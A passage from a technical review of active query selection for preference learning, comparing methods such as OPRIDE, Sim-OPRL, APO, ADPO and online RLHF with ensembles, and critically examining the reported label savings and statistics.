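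It is hard to measure how much the labels contribute, because an agent may score well on standard offline reinforcement learning problems after learning almost nothing from the queries. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in these problems with zero or with the average, and on many of them the agent did about as well as before. A hopping robot scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with a constant one. When the reward carries no information, offline methods tend to imitate the data, which works well if the data are good.

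Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on five tasks where a meaningless reward did clear harm. They scaled the results so that 100 stands for training on the true reward and 0 for a random policy. In a small maze, after 10 labels, choosing by ensemble disagreement scored 93.5 and random choice 78.2. In a larger maze, after 15, the scores were 86.4 and 71.6. Disagreement also won on a running robot, by 113.7 to 96.1, and on a kitchen task, by 105.0 to 79.6. In a traffic simulation it lost, by 89.0 to 110.1. (Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but their own results contradict this.)

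Each score averages only three runs, and the kitchen result is especially unreliable. The agent trained on the true reward scored just 0.3 there before scaling, so small differences in raw score become large percentages.

The source of the uncertainty estimate mattered at least as much as the formula. Besides ensembles, Shin and colleagues tried dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it on each pass. Mutual information did worse than random choice on all five tasks when computed from dropout, but beat random choice on three of them when computed from an ensemble.

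Six people also took part in a pilot study. Each answered 100 randomly drawn queries, and the software then chose among those. Labels chosen by disagreement produced the best policy for the larger maze, with an unscaled score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. The study shows that people's labels are good enough for the method, but not that people could have answered fewer questions, since they had answered all 100 before the software chose any.

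### Ten questions

A learner with only a few labels can't afford to spend them on parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy, as it may if it goes by disagreement between reward models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, keep the recorded pool but compare value functions instead of rewards. A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead. The software trains several reward models on the labels so far, derives a value function V from each, and picks the pair of trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that maximises

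|(V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)) − (V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂))|

where i and j are two of the value functions. Suppose the first values the trajectories at 9 and 6. If the second values them at 5 and 2, the score is (9 − 5) − (6 − 2) = 0. The two differ about the level of both trajectories, but each puts the first one 3 points ahead, so a comparison couldn't separate them. If the second value function gives 5 and 8 instead, the score is 4 + 2 = 6, and the person's answer will favour one of the two. This is a relative of information-directed reward learning, which likewise aims its questions at the choice between policies that might be best.

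OPRIDE's second component applies after the last label. It discounts future reward more heavily where the value functions vary most, so that the agent relies less on uncertain estimates of distant reward.

Yang and colleagues allowed each method 10 labels per task. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, OPRL with disagreement averaged 30.4 and information-directed reward learning averaged 57.0. They report an average of 65.3 for OPRIDE, although their ten task scores average 67.3. On six maze tasks with a simulated ant, the three methods averaged 27.1, 52.8 and 56.8, respectively. On these tasks, information-directed reward learning, which dates from 2021, already achieved most of OPRIDE's improvement over disagreement.

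To isolate the choice of questions, they held the discounting fixed and changed only the selection rule:

| Meta-World task | Random choice | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
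| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on four of the seven tasks, and slightly worse on average. OPRIDE's rule did best on all seven, but most of its gain over random choice came from peg insertion (65 points) and sweeping (50 points). Its average gain on the other five tasks was about 13 points, with almost no gain on the button task.

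Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with meaningless rewards. On a pushing task, an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, and OPRIDE's 10 labels raised this only to 59.1. On sweeping, they raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5. With OPRL, the older method, 10 labels led to scores of 10.6 on pushing and 6.8 on sweeping, well below those from zero reward. A reward model fitted to a few badly chosen comparisons can lead the agent away from recorded behaviour that was already decent.

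### What a recording leaves out

Premise 3 requires that the learner can make any query and that the answers arrive in time. Using recorded data can violate the first requirement even if annotators answer instantly. In the driving example, where the two features are progress and closeness to other cars, suppose that every recorded driver kept the same distance from other cars. The closeness entry of ψ is then zero for every pair in the pool, so no comparison can reveal the weight on closeness. The smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix stays at zero regardless of how the pairs are chosen or how many are labelled.

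The gap matters only if a good policy would have used the missing behaviour. The learner needs coverage, meaning data from which it can learn about the options a good policy would choose. The recordings gave enough coverage for the circling ball because they contained short pieces of the circle, though not the whole circle.

A learner can try to widen the pool of trajectories by simulating new ones. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proposes Sim-OPRL, which first fits an ensemble of world models to the recordings. A world model predicts what happens after each action. For every reward model that the labels have not ruled out, Sim-OPRL then trains the policy that would be best inside this learned world. It simulates these policies and shows a person the two trajectories for which the reward models' predictions of the preferred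 one differ most.

When choosing questions, the method is optimistic about uncertain rewards but pessimistic about uncertain predictions of the world. Any policy that might turn out to be best can appear in a question, but the method subtracts a penalty wherever its world models disagree, because questions about situations the learner can't predict would be wasted. After the last label, it becomes pessimistic about rewards as well and trains a final policy that avoids anything uncertain.

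Pace and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed is of the order of

log(1/δ) / (ε − ε_T)²

where ε is the shortfall from the best policy that the user will accept, ε_T is the part of the shortfall caused by errors in the world model, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the user accepts a shortfall of 20 points and the world model costs 5 of them, the denominator is 225. If the world model costs 15, the denominator is 25, and the learner needs nine times as many labels. As the cost approaches 20, the number grows without limit.

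The corresponding bound for asking about recorded trajectories contains an extra factor, which can be very large if the recordings cover the best policy poorly. The bound also implies that choosing queries by uncertainty needs no more labels than choosing them at random, provided the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. A few networks trained on ten labels are unlikely to provide such estimates, which may be why choosing queries by the networks' disagreement sometimes did worse than random choice in OPRIDE's tests.

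The experiments counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The last column gives a method that may act in the real environment and ask about what happens there:

| Task | Recorded pool, chosen by uncertainty | Sim-OPRL | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
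| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Asking about simulated trajectories reduced the number of labels needed by 23 to 30% on the three middle tasks and by 65% on sepsis. Part of that reduction comes from the rule for choosing questions, because Sim-OPRL chooses them to find the best policy, while the pool-based method chooses them to learn the reward in general. OPRIDE gets some of the same benefit using only trajectories from the pool, and Yang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include Sim-OPRL, so it is unclear how much the simulated trajectories add.

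The last column shows what the learner loses by not being able to act in the real environment. On sepsis, a learner with that access needed a third as many labels as Sim-OPRL, because each trial also corrected its model of how patients respond. All five tasks are simulations with known rewards. A clinician comparing two invented patient histories would probably answer less consistently than a reward formula. Pace and colleagues point out, however, that invented histories have an advantage in medicine because the expert never has to see a real patient's record.

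On the small test problem, the learner needed more labels when the recorded dataset was smaller or showed poor behaviour. This held for questions about both recorded and simulated trajectories. The exception was a dataset made up entirely of optimal behaviour. It covered the best policy perfectly, but its trajectories were too alike for people's comparisons to teach the learner much.

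## Choosing which language model responses people compare

Queries about a robot are limited to behaviour that has been recorded or can be simulated, but a language model can generate any number of responses to any prompt, each for far less than the cost of a human label. The learner has to choose which prompts to use, how many responses to generate for each, and which two a person should compare. Most practical systems, as described in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), draw prompts uniformly at random, generate a pair of responses to each and send all the pairs to annotators.

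The feature difference ψ is computed as before, but both responses answer the same prompt, so features that depend only on the prompt cancel out. The features usually come from the language model's last layer and number in the hundreds or thousands. Some methods select pairs with a large predicted reward gap, while others select pairs with a small one.

### Undecided prompts and large gaps

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built a selection rule for DPO. Each round has four steps:

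1. Draw a large batch of prompts at random.
2. Keep the prompts on which the current model is least decided about its response.
3. Generate two responses to each of these prompts, and keep the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.
4. Collect labels for those pairs, add them to the earlier labels, and run DPO on the whole set.

Step 2 uses the entropy of the model's responses, which the software estimates by sampling responses and averaging −log π(y|x). The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so prompts that call for long answers tend to score high even if the model already produces responses that people prefer.

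Step 3 seems to contradict the information matrix, whose factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is least sure which answer the person will prefer. Muldrew and colleagues base the step on the extra weight that DPO gives to pairs the model ranks incorrectly. Each label's weight is the probability the model gave to the person preferring the other answer. If the implicit gap is 3, a label that contradicts the model has a weight of 0.95, and a label that confirms it has a weight of 0.05. If the gap is 0, the weight is 0.5 for either label. The largest weights therefore come from pairs with large gaps, when the label contradicts the model.

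However, the learner can't identify in advance which confident predictions are wrong. If the model misranks 30% of the pairs with a gap of 3, the average weight of their labels is 0.32, less than the 0.5 for a tie. The average exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong more than half the time. A likelier reason for the rule to work is that two responses with a large implicit gap also tend to differ a lot, which makes them more informative as long as the gap stays below about 2.4. In the first round, the rule can't distinguish between pairs, because the model hasn't yet moved from its starting point and every implicit reward is zero.

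Muldrew and colleagues tested models of about 1 billion parameters on sentiment and summarisation tasks, with GPT-4 as a simulated annotator. They chose GPT-4 after having it and GPT-3.5 label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%, while random answers would match 50% of the time. Active selection raised the win rate by 1 to 6% on average. GPT-4 also judged the final responses, so the gain measures agreement with GPT-4. The researchers cite evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people on summaries about as well as people agree with one another.

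Each round trains a fresh copy of the starting model on all the labels so far. Over ten equal rounds, training processes 5.5 times as many examples as a single run on the final dataset would. Muldrew and colleagues accept this because they assume that labels cost more than training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same two-stage rule against random choice on newer models.

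### Asking only about close calls

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use the implicit gap in the opposite way. Their method, ADPO, goes through a set of prompts that each come with two responses. A person labels the pair if the implicit gap between the responses is below a threshold. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction as the label. With their threshold of 1.5, this happens whenever the model gives one response at least an 82% chance of being preferred.

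ADPO grew out of an algorithm for linear rewards that does have a guarantee. However many prompts arrive, the number of queries stays below the order of

d² / Δ²

where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response. A designer has to know Δ to set the threshold, or try several values. In text, Δ can be tiny, since two responses may differ by a single comma. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100.

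The linear algorithm requests a preference label when it has little information about the feature difference ψ between two responses. ADPO instead requests one when the predicted reward gap between them is small, so it can't distinguish a lack of information from a near-tie. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover ADPO.

They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, with a dataset of about 62,000 pairs that already had labels. ADPO used 32,000 of them. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers six standard benchmarks:

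| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8k (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| Ordinary DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| Ordinary DPO, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 28.81 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO outperforms DPO with about half the labels. But DPO had made 96% of its total gain after 35,700 labels, so stopping it early would also have saved almost half the labels. ADPO's lead of 0.35 points also comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO scored 0.31 points lower than DPO on average.

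In the last row, the model skipped the pairs it was confident about instead of training on its own predictions for them, and it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, which used fewer labels. ADPO's gain therefore seems to come from training on those confident predictions, and the choice of pairs added nothing measurable. With a threshold of 1.0, the model needed only 16,000 labels, but its maths score fell to 20.39, well below its score before any preference training. None of the six benchmarks measures which responses people prefer.

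### Pairs the labels have not covered

Das and colleagues' method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), ignores the size of the predicted gap and considers how uncertain it is. For each prompt, APO finds the two responses with the largest value of

√(ψᵀM⁻¹ψ)

where M is the information matrix of the labels so far, with a small constant added to its diagonal. This is the standard error of the predicted reward gap, and it is large if earlier comparisons did not cover the ways in which these two responses differ. APO then asks about the prompt whose pair has the highest score, refits the reward model and starts again. After the last label, it averages all its estimates of the reward and answers each prompt with the response that scores highest.

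The guarantee concerns the suboptimality gap, which is the reward that the final policy loses on its worst prompt compared with the best available response. Das and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, put the guarantees in this line of work typically at the order of

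d / √N

with d again the number of features. Halving the gap takes four times as many labels, and so does keeping it constant when the number of features doubles. With 2,000 features, d/√N falls to 1 only after 4 million labels. The expression omits constants, so it can't predict an actual budget, but a guarantee of this kind offers little assurance to a team that can afford 5,000 labels. APO's bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the parameters of the problem, although Das and colleagues reduced it to the square root of what earlier work required.

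They also constructed a problem on which choosing prompts at random fails. It has 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and the better response leads by 9.2 on every prompt. The feature difference is (1, 0) on 9,999 prompts and (−0.5, 0.87) on the remaining one. A learner that draws 100 prompts at random has at least a 98% chance of missing the odd prompt and seeing the better response win every time. It then concludes that only the first feature matters, and picks the worse response on the odd prompt. APO queries that prompt by its second question, because the other prompts give no information about the second feature.

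Das and colleagues describe this as the first proof that choosing prompts at random can fail in RLHF. The proof depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the random learner loses less than 0.001. A team that worries about rare medical emergencies may reasonably care about the worst prompt, but most chatbot users would not notice the difference. Das and colleagues also report that a batch version of APO did significantly better than uniform sampling in experiments with GPT-2 on film reviews and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on chatbot dialogues.

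APO ignores how predictable the next answer is. D-optimality takes this into account, so a pair with a predicted gap of 4 needs 14 times the variance of a pair with a predicted tie to get the same score. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this criterion to DPO. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward gap is β(θ − θ₀) · ψ, where θ and θ₀ are the parameters of the policy and its starting point. Each label is then again a noisy measurement along ψ, so the criterion carries over.

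According to Zhao and Jun, Kveton and colleagues found an equivalent form of the rule that avoids computing the determinant, and also bounded the worst-case error in the predicted gaps. Han and colleagues note that the same work has an offline version, which picks an informative subset of comparisons that people have already labelled. Training on this subset takes less computation but does not reduce the number of labels people have to provide.

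### Preferences that are already settled

APO and the D-optimal rule both try to make the predicted gaps more precise. Zhao and Jun argue that this can waste labels, because the learner may already know which response is better without knowing by how much. Suppose it predicts a gap of 2 on one pair and is confident that the true gap lies between 0.5 and 3.5. On another pair, it predicts 0.2 and is confident that the truth lies between −0.3 and 0.7. APO asks about the pair with the wider interval, even though the better response there is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy method asks about the pair with the largest value of

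width − |predicted gap|

where the width is the distance from the prediction to either end of the interval. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. Here it is −0.5 for the pair with the wide interval and 0.3 for the other.

The rules in this section can all disagree, as five invented pairs show. In the last column, the width is two standard errors:

| Pair | Predicted gap | Standard error | D-optimal score | Width minus gap |
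|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Muldrew and colleagues' method favors large gaps, so it chooses pair 1. APO chooses pair 2, the D-optimal rule chooses pair 3, and Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair 4. ADPO would send pairs 4 and 5 to a person and label the rest itself.

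Zhao and Jun show how many labels their rule can save in a simple case. Each of d pairs tests a different feature, and the reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. APO spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about d/ε² of them to identify the better response in every pair. The greedy rule soon stops selecting the easy pairs and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, APO needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, before constants and logarithmic factors.

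They also give a second, more elaborate algorithm, with a bound on the labels it needs that depends on the actual reward gaps and not only on the worst case. The main term of the bound is proportional to

ρ = min over allocations, max over pairs, of ψᵀH⁻¹ψ / (w · ψ)²

where w holds the true reward weights, an allocation says what share of the labels each pair gets, and H is the average information per label under that allocation. A pair is hard if its gap is small compared with the error in estimating it. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method that works on every such problem can do much better than this term. How much better depends on the largest reward gap B, through a factor of 1/(8p(1 − p)), with p the probability of the expected answer at that gap. The factor is 7 if B is 4 and 51 if B is 6.

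The algorithm with this guarantee needs far too many labels to be practical as written. With 100 pairs, 15 features and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the length of its initial warm-up phase gives a minimum of nearly 5 million labels. After the main rounds, the learner also has to ask all the questions from those rounds again, because the confidence intervals are valid only for questions that did not depend on earlier answers. In their test on 100 synthetic pairs with 15 features, Zhao and Jun cut the warm-up to 75 labels and let the learner use every label it had collected. This practical version settled more pairs than five other methods, including random choice, with up to 20,000 labels. At 20,000 labels, each pair gets an average of 200 answers. The theory assumes that each answer is a fresh draw from the Bradley-Terry model, but a real annotator who saw the same two responses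 again would probably repeat the first answer.

A more basic objection is to the learner's goal of ranking every pair correctly, which leads it to use most of its labels on the pairs where a mistake loses the least reward. If two responses differ in reward by 0.01, it hardly matters which one the model ranks higher. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than identify the best response. If a prompt has three responses, a model that identifies the best one has a suboptimality gap of zero even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order, and training may depend on that order.

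The greedy rule was tested on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, a collection of chatbot dialogues with recorded human choices. The features came from a frozen Gemma 2 model, so only the final linear layer learned from the labels. Averaged over 50 runs, with labels arriving in batches of 50, the greedy rule led to consistently better predictions of held-out choices than random selection, APO and the D-optimal rule. The D-optimal rule did well early and then improved little. A rule that always selected the pair with a predicted preference closest to 50-50 started slowly but nearly caught up.

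The team then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two much larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule beat every other method at all three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on these rewards, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy.

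### Choosing every pair before the first answer

Han and colleagues begin with the final policy. They take the usual RLHF objective, with its KL penalty, and ask how far a policy trained with DPO falls short of the best one after n labels. Their answer is a shortfall of the order of

tr(F Σ⁻¹) / n

Here Σ is the average of ψψᵀ over the chosen pairs, scaled by β². It measures how well those pairs cover each direction in parameter space. The policy's Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly the policy's response probabilities change when the parameters move in each direction. In the simplest case, the trace tr(F Σ⁻¹) is the sum, over all directions, of this sensitivity divided by the coverage.

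Suppose two directions have importances of 100 and 1, and each comparison tests one of them. An even split of the labels gives a sum of 100/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 202. If the learner uses ten labels on the important direction for every one on the other, the sum falls to 121, so it needs 40% fewer labels for the same result. D-optimality would choose the even split because it doesn't weight directions by their importance to the policy.

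Han and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which means that no method of learning from the same pairs can beat this expression by more than a constant factor. The shortfall shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√N in APO's guarantee. APO's final policy always picks the response with the highest predicted reward, so a small error can make it switch to a worse response. A policy with a KL penalty changes smoothly with its parameters, and near the optimum the loss grows only with the square of the error. The upper bound applies only once n passes a threshold that grows with the number of parameters.

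The ideal choice of pairs depends on the best policy, which the learner doesn't yet know. Han and colleagues substitute the starting policy, on the grounds that the KL penalty keeps the two close together. They prove that this loses at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the two policies are. The formula for choosing pairs then doesn't depend on the labels. A team can generate all the responses, choose all the pairs and send them to annotators in one batch, so premise 3 no longer requires any answers to arrive in time for the next choice. But the learner can't change which pairs it chooses if the early answers are surprising.

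The theory assumes more than that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the best policy exactly, and the scores that define the policy must be bounded. The bound lets Han and colleagues drop the factor p(1 − p) from Σ and treat close and lopsided comparisons alike, but that factor varies about a hundredfold if reward gaps can reach 6. For every prompt and every direction the learner might need, the pool must also contain two responses that differ noticeably in that direction. Eight responses can differ in at most seven independent directions, and two responses in only one. Their largest experiment used two responses per prompt and 128 features, so this condition could not hold there.

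In synthetic problems that satisfy the theory's assumptions, the version based on the starting policy did almost as well as one that knew the best policy in advance, while choosing pairs at random required more labels. Sampling responses according to how likely the starting policy was to produce them did poorly. The standard pipeline gets its pairs in much the same way, so it may have the same problem. If the model strongly favours a few responses, most of the comparisons will be among those few.

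Han and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In one test, they chose 175 comparisons from a pool of 1,000 prompts with two responses each. In another, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The baselines used the first 175 prompts in the first test and the first two responses to each prompt in the second. This amounts to random choice if the prompts are in no particular order. The chosen pairs led to more reward than the baselines at the same KL divergence in both the first test, which was repeated 30 times, and the second, which was repeated 80 times.

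The largest experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Pythia, and 160,800 comparisons from the helpful-harmless dataset. Han and colleagues selected 50 or 60% of them and trained on the existing labels. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's answers to 500 test prompts with the responses that people had preferred in the dataset. Training on the selected comparisons produced a higher win rate than training on the baseline at all three sampling temperatures. But the baseline was the first 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons in the file, and the dataset mixes comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. If the file groups similar comparisons together, a random sample of the same size might have performed better than this baseline. The experiment also gives little indication of how the method would perform when labels are scarce, because it used more than 80,000 of them.

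## Whether chosen comparisons beat random ones

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. Oh and colleagues found that actively chosen comparisons trained language models no better than random ones, although each training cycle took 20 times as long. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained in the usual way on 200,000 (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). Both studies bear on the first two premises, that some comparisons tell the learner much more than others and that it can recognise them in advance. But the studies use different baselines, and only part of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from choosing comparisons.

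### An early negative result

Doubts about active selection for language models go back to Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained a 417-million-parameter model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. People had already labelled nearly 93,000 pairs of summaries, and the learner could look up 4,096 of those labels. To choose each label, it drew 16 pairs at random and took the pair its selection rule ranked highest.

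Three rules for choosing pairs were compared with random selection. The first picked the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50-50, and the second picked the pair on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a random member of the ensemble and then the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, none of the rules led to significantly better predictions of held-out human choices than random selection did.

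The 50-50 rule probably failed because it selects the pairs on which people's answers are noisiest. The variance rule should have avoided this problem. To find out why it didn't help, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the whole dataset. This gave them the true probability of every answer, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. At best, the variance explained about 13% of the variation in error.

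Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because each began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new final layer. Staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few labels, but if they are right, it also makes the copies' predictions agree where they should differ.

This result counts mainly against premise 2, though premise 1 may also have failed. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that the pairs in the dataset may have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have done much better than random. The experiment also left little room for improvement, because even after training on all the comparisons, their model agreed with people only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

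### Random choice in online DPO

Oh and colleagues' learner could generate new pairs during training. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, an AI judge labels some of the resulting pairs, and DPO updates the policy. One version selects pairs at random, and the other uses Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which favours prompts for which the policy's output is uncertain and pairs with a large gap in implicit reward between the two responses. Both versions get the same number of labels.

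The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions) with 10,000 examples each. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before preference training.

Oh and colleagues report 27 combinations of judge, model and task, nearly all with three runs per method. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and active choice in 10. With the GPT-5 judges, random choice had the higher rate in all six combinations. When the full GPT-5 labelled responses from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively chosen ones. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference, so training on the actively chosen pairs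 did not improve the model's responses by GPT-5's judgment.

Active choice did better on a second measure, the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Some models lost much of their general ability during training, and the active rule sometimes prevented this. The clearest cases involve Gemma-2B:

| Task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
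|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 0.789 | 0.974 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 0.736 | 0.727 | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 0.685 | 0.651 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| General instructions, Skywork | 0.530 | 0.560 | −9.63 | −9.40 |

The large losses come from occasional runs that collapse. With Beaver and random choice, the standard deviation across runs was 15.9 points, which would fit one run losing nearly 30 points and the other two losing almost nothing. Such a collapse may not show up in the win rate. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver still scored them above the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

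Average accuracy fell by more than 5 points in seven of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active choice. Whenever active choice led by more than 5 percentage points in win rate, random choice had caused one of these losses. But active choice did not reliably prevent them. On general instructions with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points with either method, and with DeBERTa as the judge, active choice caused Llama-3.2-3B's 9-point loss.

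A training cycle took 8.95 seconds with random pairs and 180.93 seconds with chosen ones, because the active rule has to generate and score a pool of candidates. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra computing is hard to justify. They suggest that a well-pretrained model needs little steering, and that its own responses already make good comparisons.

Their evidence covers only one selection rule, which doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, classes Muldrew and colleagues' method among those that treat the gap between two predicted rewards as the uncertainty. Researchers also disagree about which pairs to select. *CoAct* (2026) attributes to Muldrew and colleagues a rule that selects the pairs with the least certain predicted preference, whereas Oh and colleagues select those with the largest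 gap.

Three runs are also too few to detect a modest benefit. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, as some did here, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. The losses with the GPT-5 judges on general instructions are harder to attribute to chance, because in most cases those win rates varied much less between runs.

### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

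Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained it with four algorithms:

1. **Offline RLHF.** The starting policy generates all the response pairs. The team fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the policy against it.
2. **Periodic RLHF.** After every 25,600 labels, the team retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the labels so far. The new policy then generates the next pairs.
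3. **Online RLHF.** The reward model and policy both get a small update after every 64 labels. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the annotator compares two of them, drawn at random.
4. **Information-directed exploration.** This is online RLHF with a selection rule. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 responses, the annotator gets the one on which an ensemble's predictions vary most.

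The ensemble has 100 small networks that share the reward model's lower layers. Each adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random network. The random networks differ between members, so the members' predictions differ until training on labels brings them together. This design, an example of an epistemic neural network, addresses the problem that Gleave and Irving suspected, and it increases the parameter count by less than 5%.

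One prompt is to classify the sentiment of a comment about water in vegetables as positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A random draw can easily produce a pair like the first, and a label on it is almost useless. This directly supports premise 1, at least for short answers.

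The headline result compares the fourth algorithm with the first, so it combines the effects of using online data and choosing pairs. Only the difference between the third and fourth isolates the effect of choosing pairs. That comparison is fairly well controlled, since both generate 16 responses per prompt and update at the same pace. The fourth algorithm's reward model also has a larger final section, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change didn't help the other algorithms.

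They plot win rates for all four and conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, interprets the curves similarly: periodic and plain online training help but do not close the gap. Choosing pairs therefore seems to add something beyond online data. But Asghari and colleagues quantify only the combined saving. They don't state how many labels plain online training needs to reach the same win rate, so the saving can't be divided between the two. The periodic curve doesn't help at the headline point of 20,000 labels either, because periodic training has not yet reached its first retraining and is still collecting the same kind of data as offline training.

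Earlier work by the same group suggests that choosing comparisons can reduce the number of labels needed even when the language model stays fixed. In *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained only the reward model. They report reaching high performance with far fewer queries, and found that the uncertainty estimate and the rule that used it to choose queries were both critical.

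Part of the online gain depends on a fix unrelated to choosing queries. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The training signal for a response is p − 1/2, where p is the predicted chance that it beats the other response. If p is 0.7 for one response, its signal is 0.2, which pushes it up, and the other's is −0.2, which pushes it down. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both signals. Adding 0.05, for example, would change them to 0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse in their experiments with almost no downside. It might also prevent some of the collapses that Oh and colleagues saw, although they used DPO, so the fix would not carry over directly.

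### What the simulator leaves open

In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied all the labels and computed the win rates on 1,000 held-out prompts. This simulator is much larger than the model being trained, so its preferences are not trivial to learn. But it draws every label from the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumes. Real annotators get tired, disagree with one another and misread long responses, and the experiments don't show how well the ensemble's variance would separate missing knowledge from that kind of noise.

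The paper also projects that the saving will reach 1,000-fold at a million labels. This figure is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rate of each method after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

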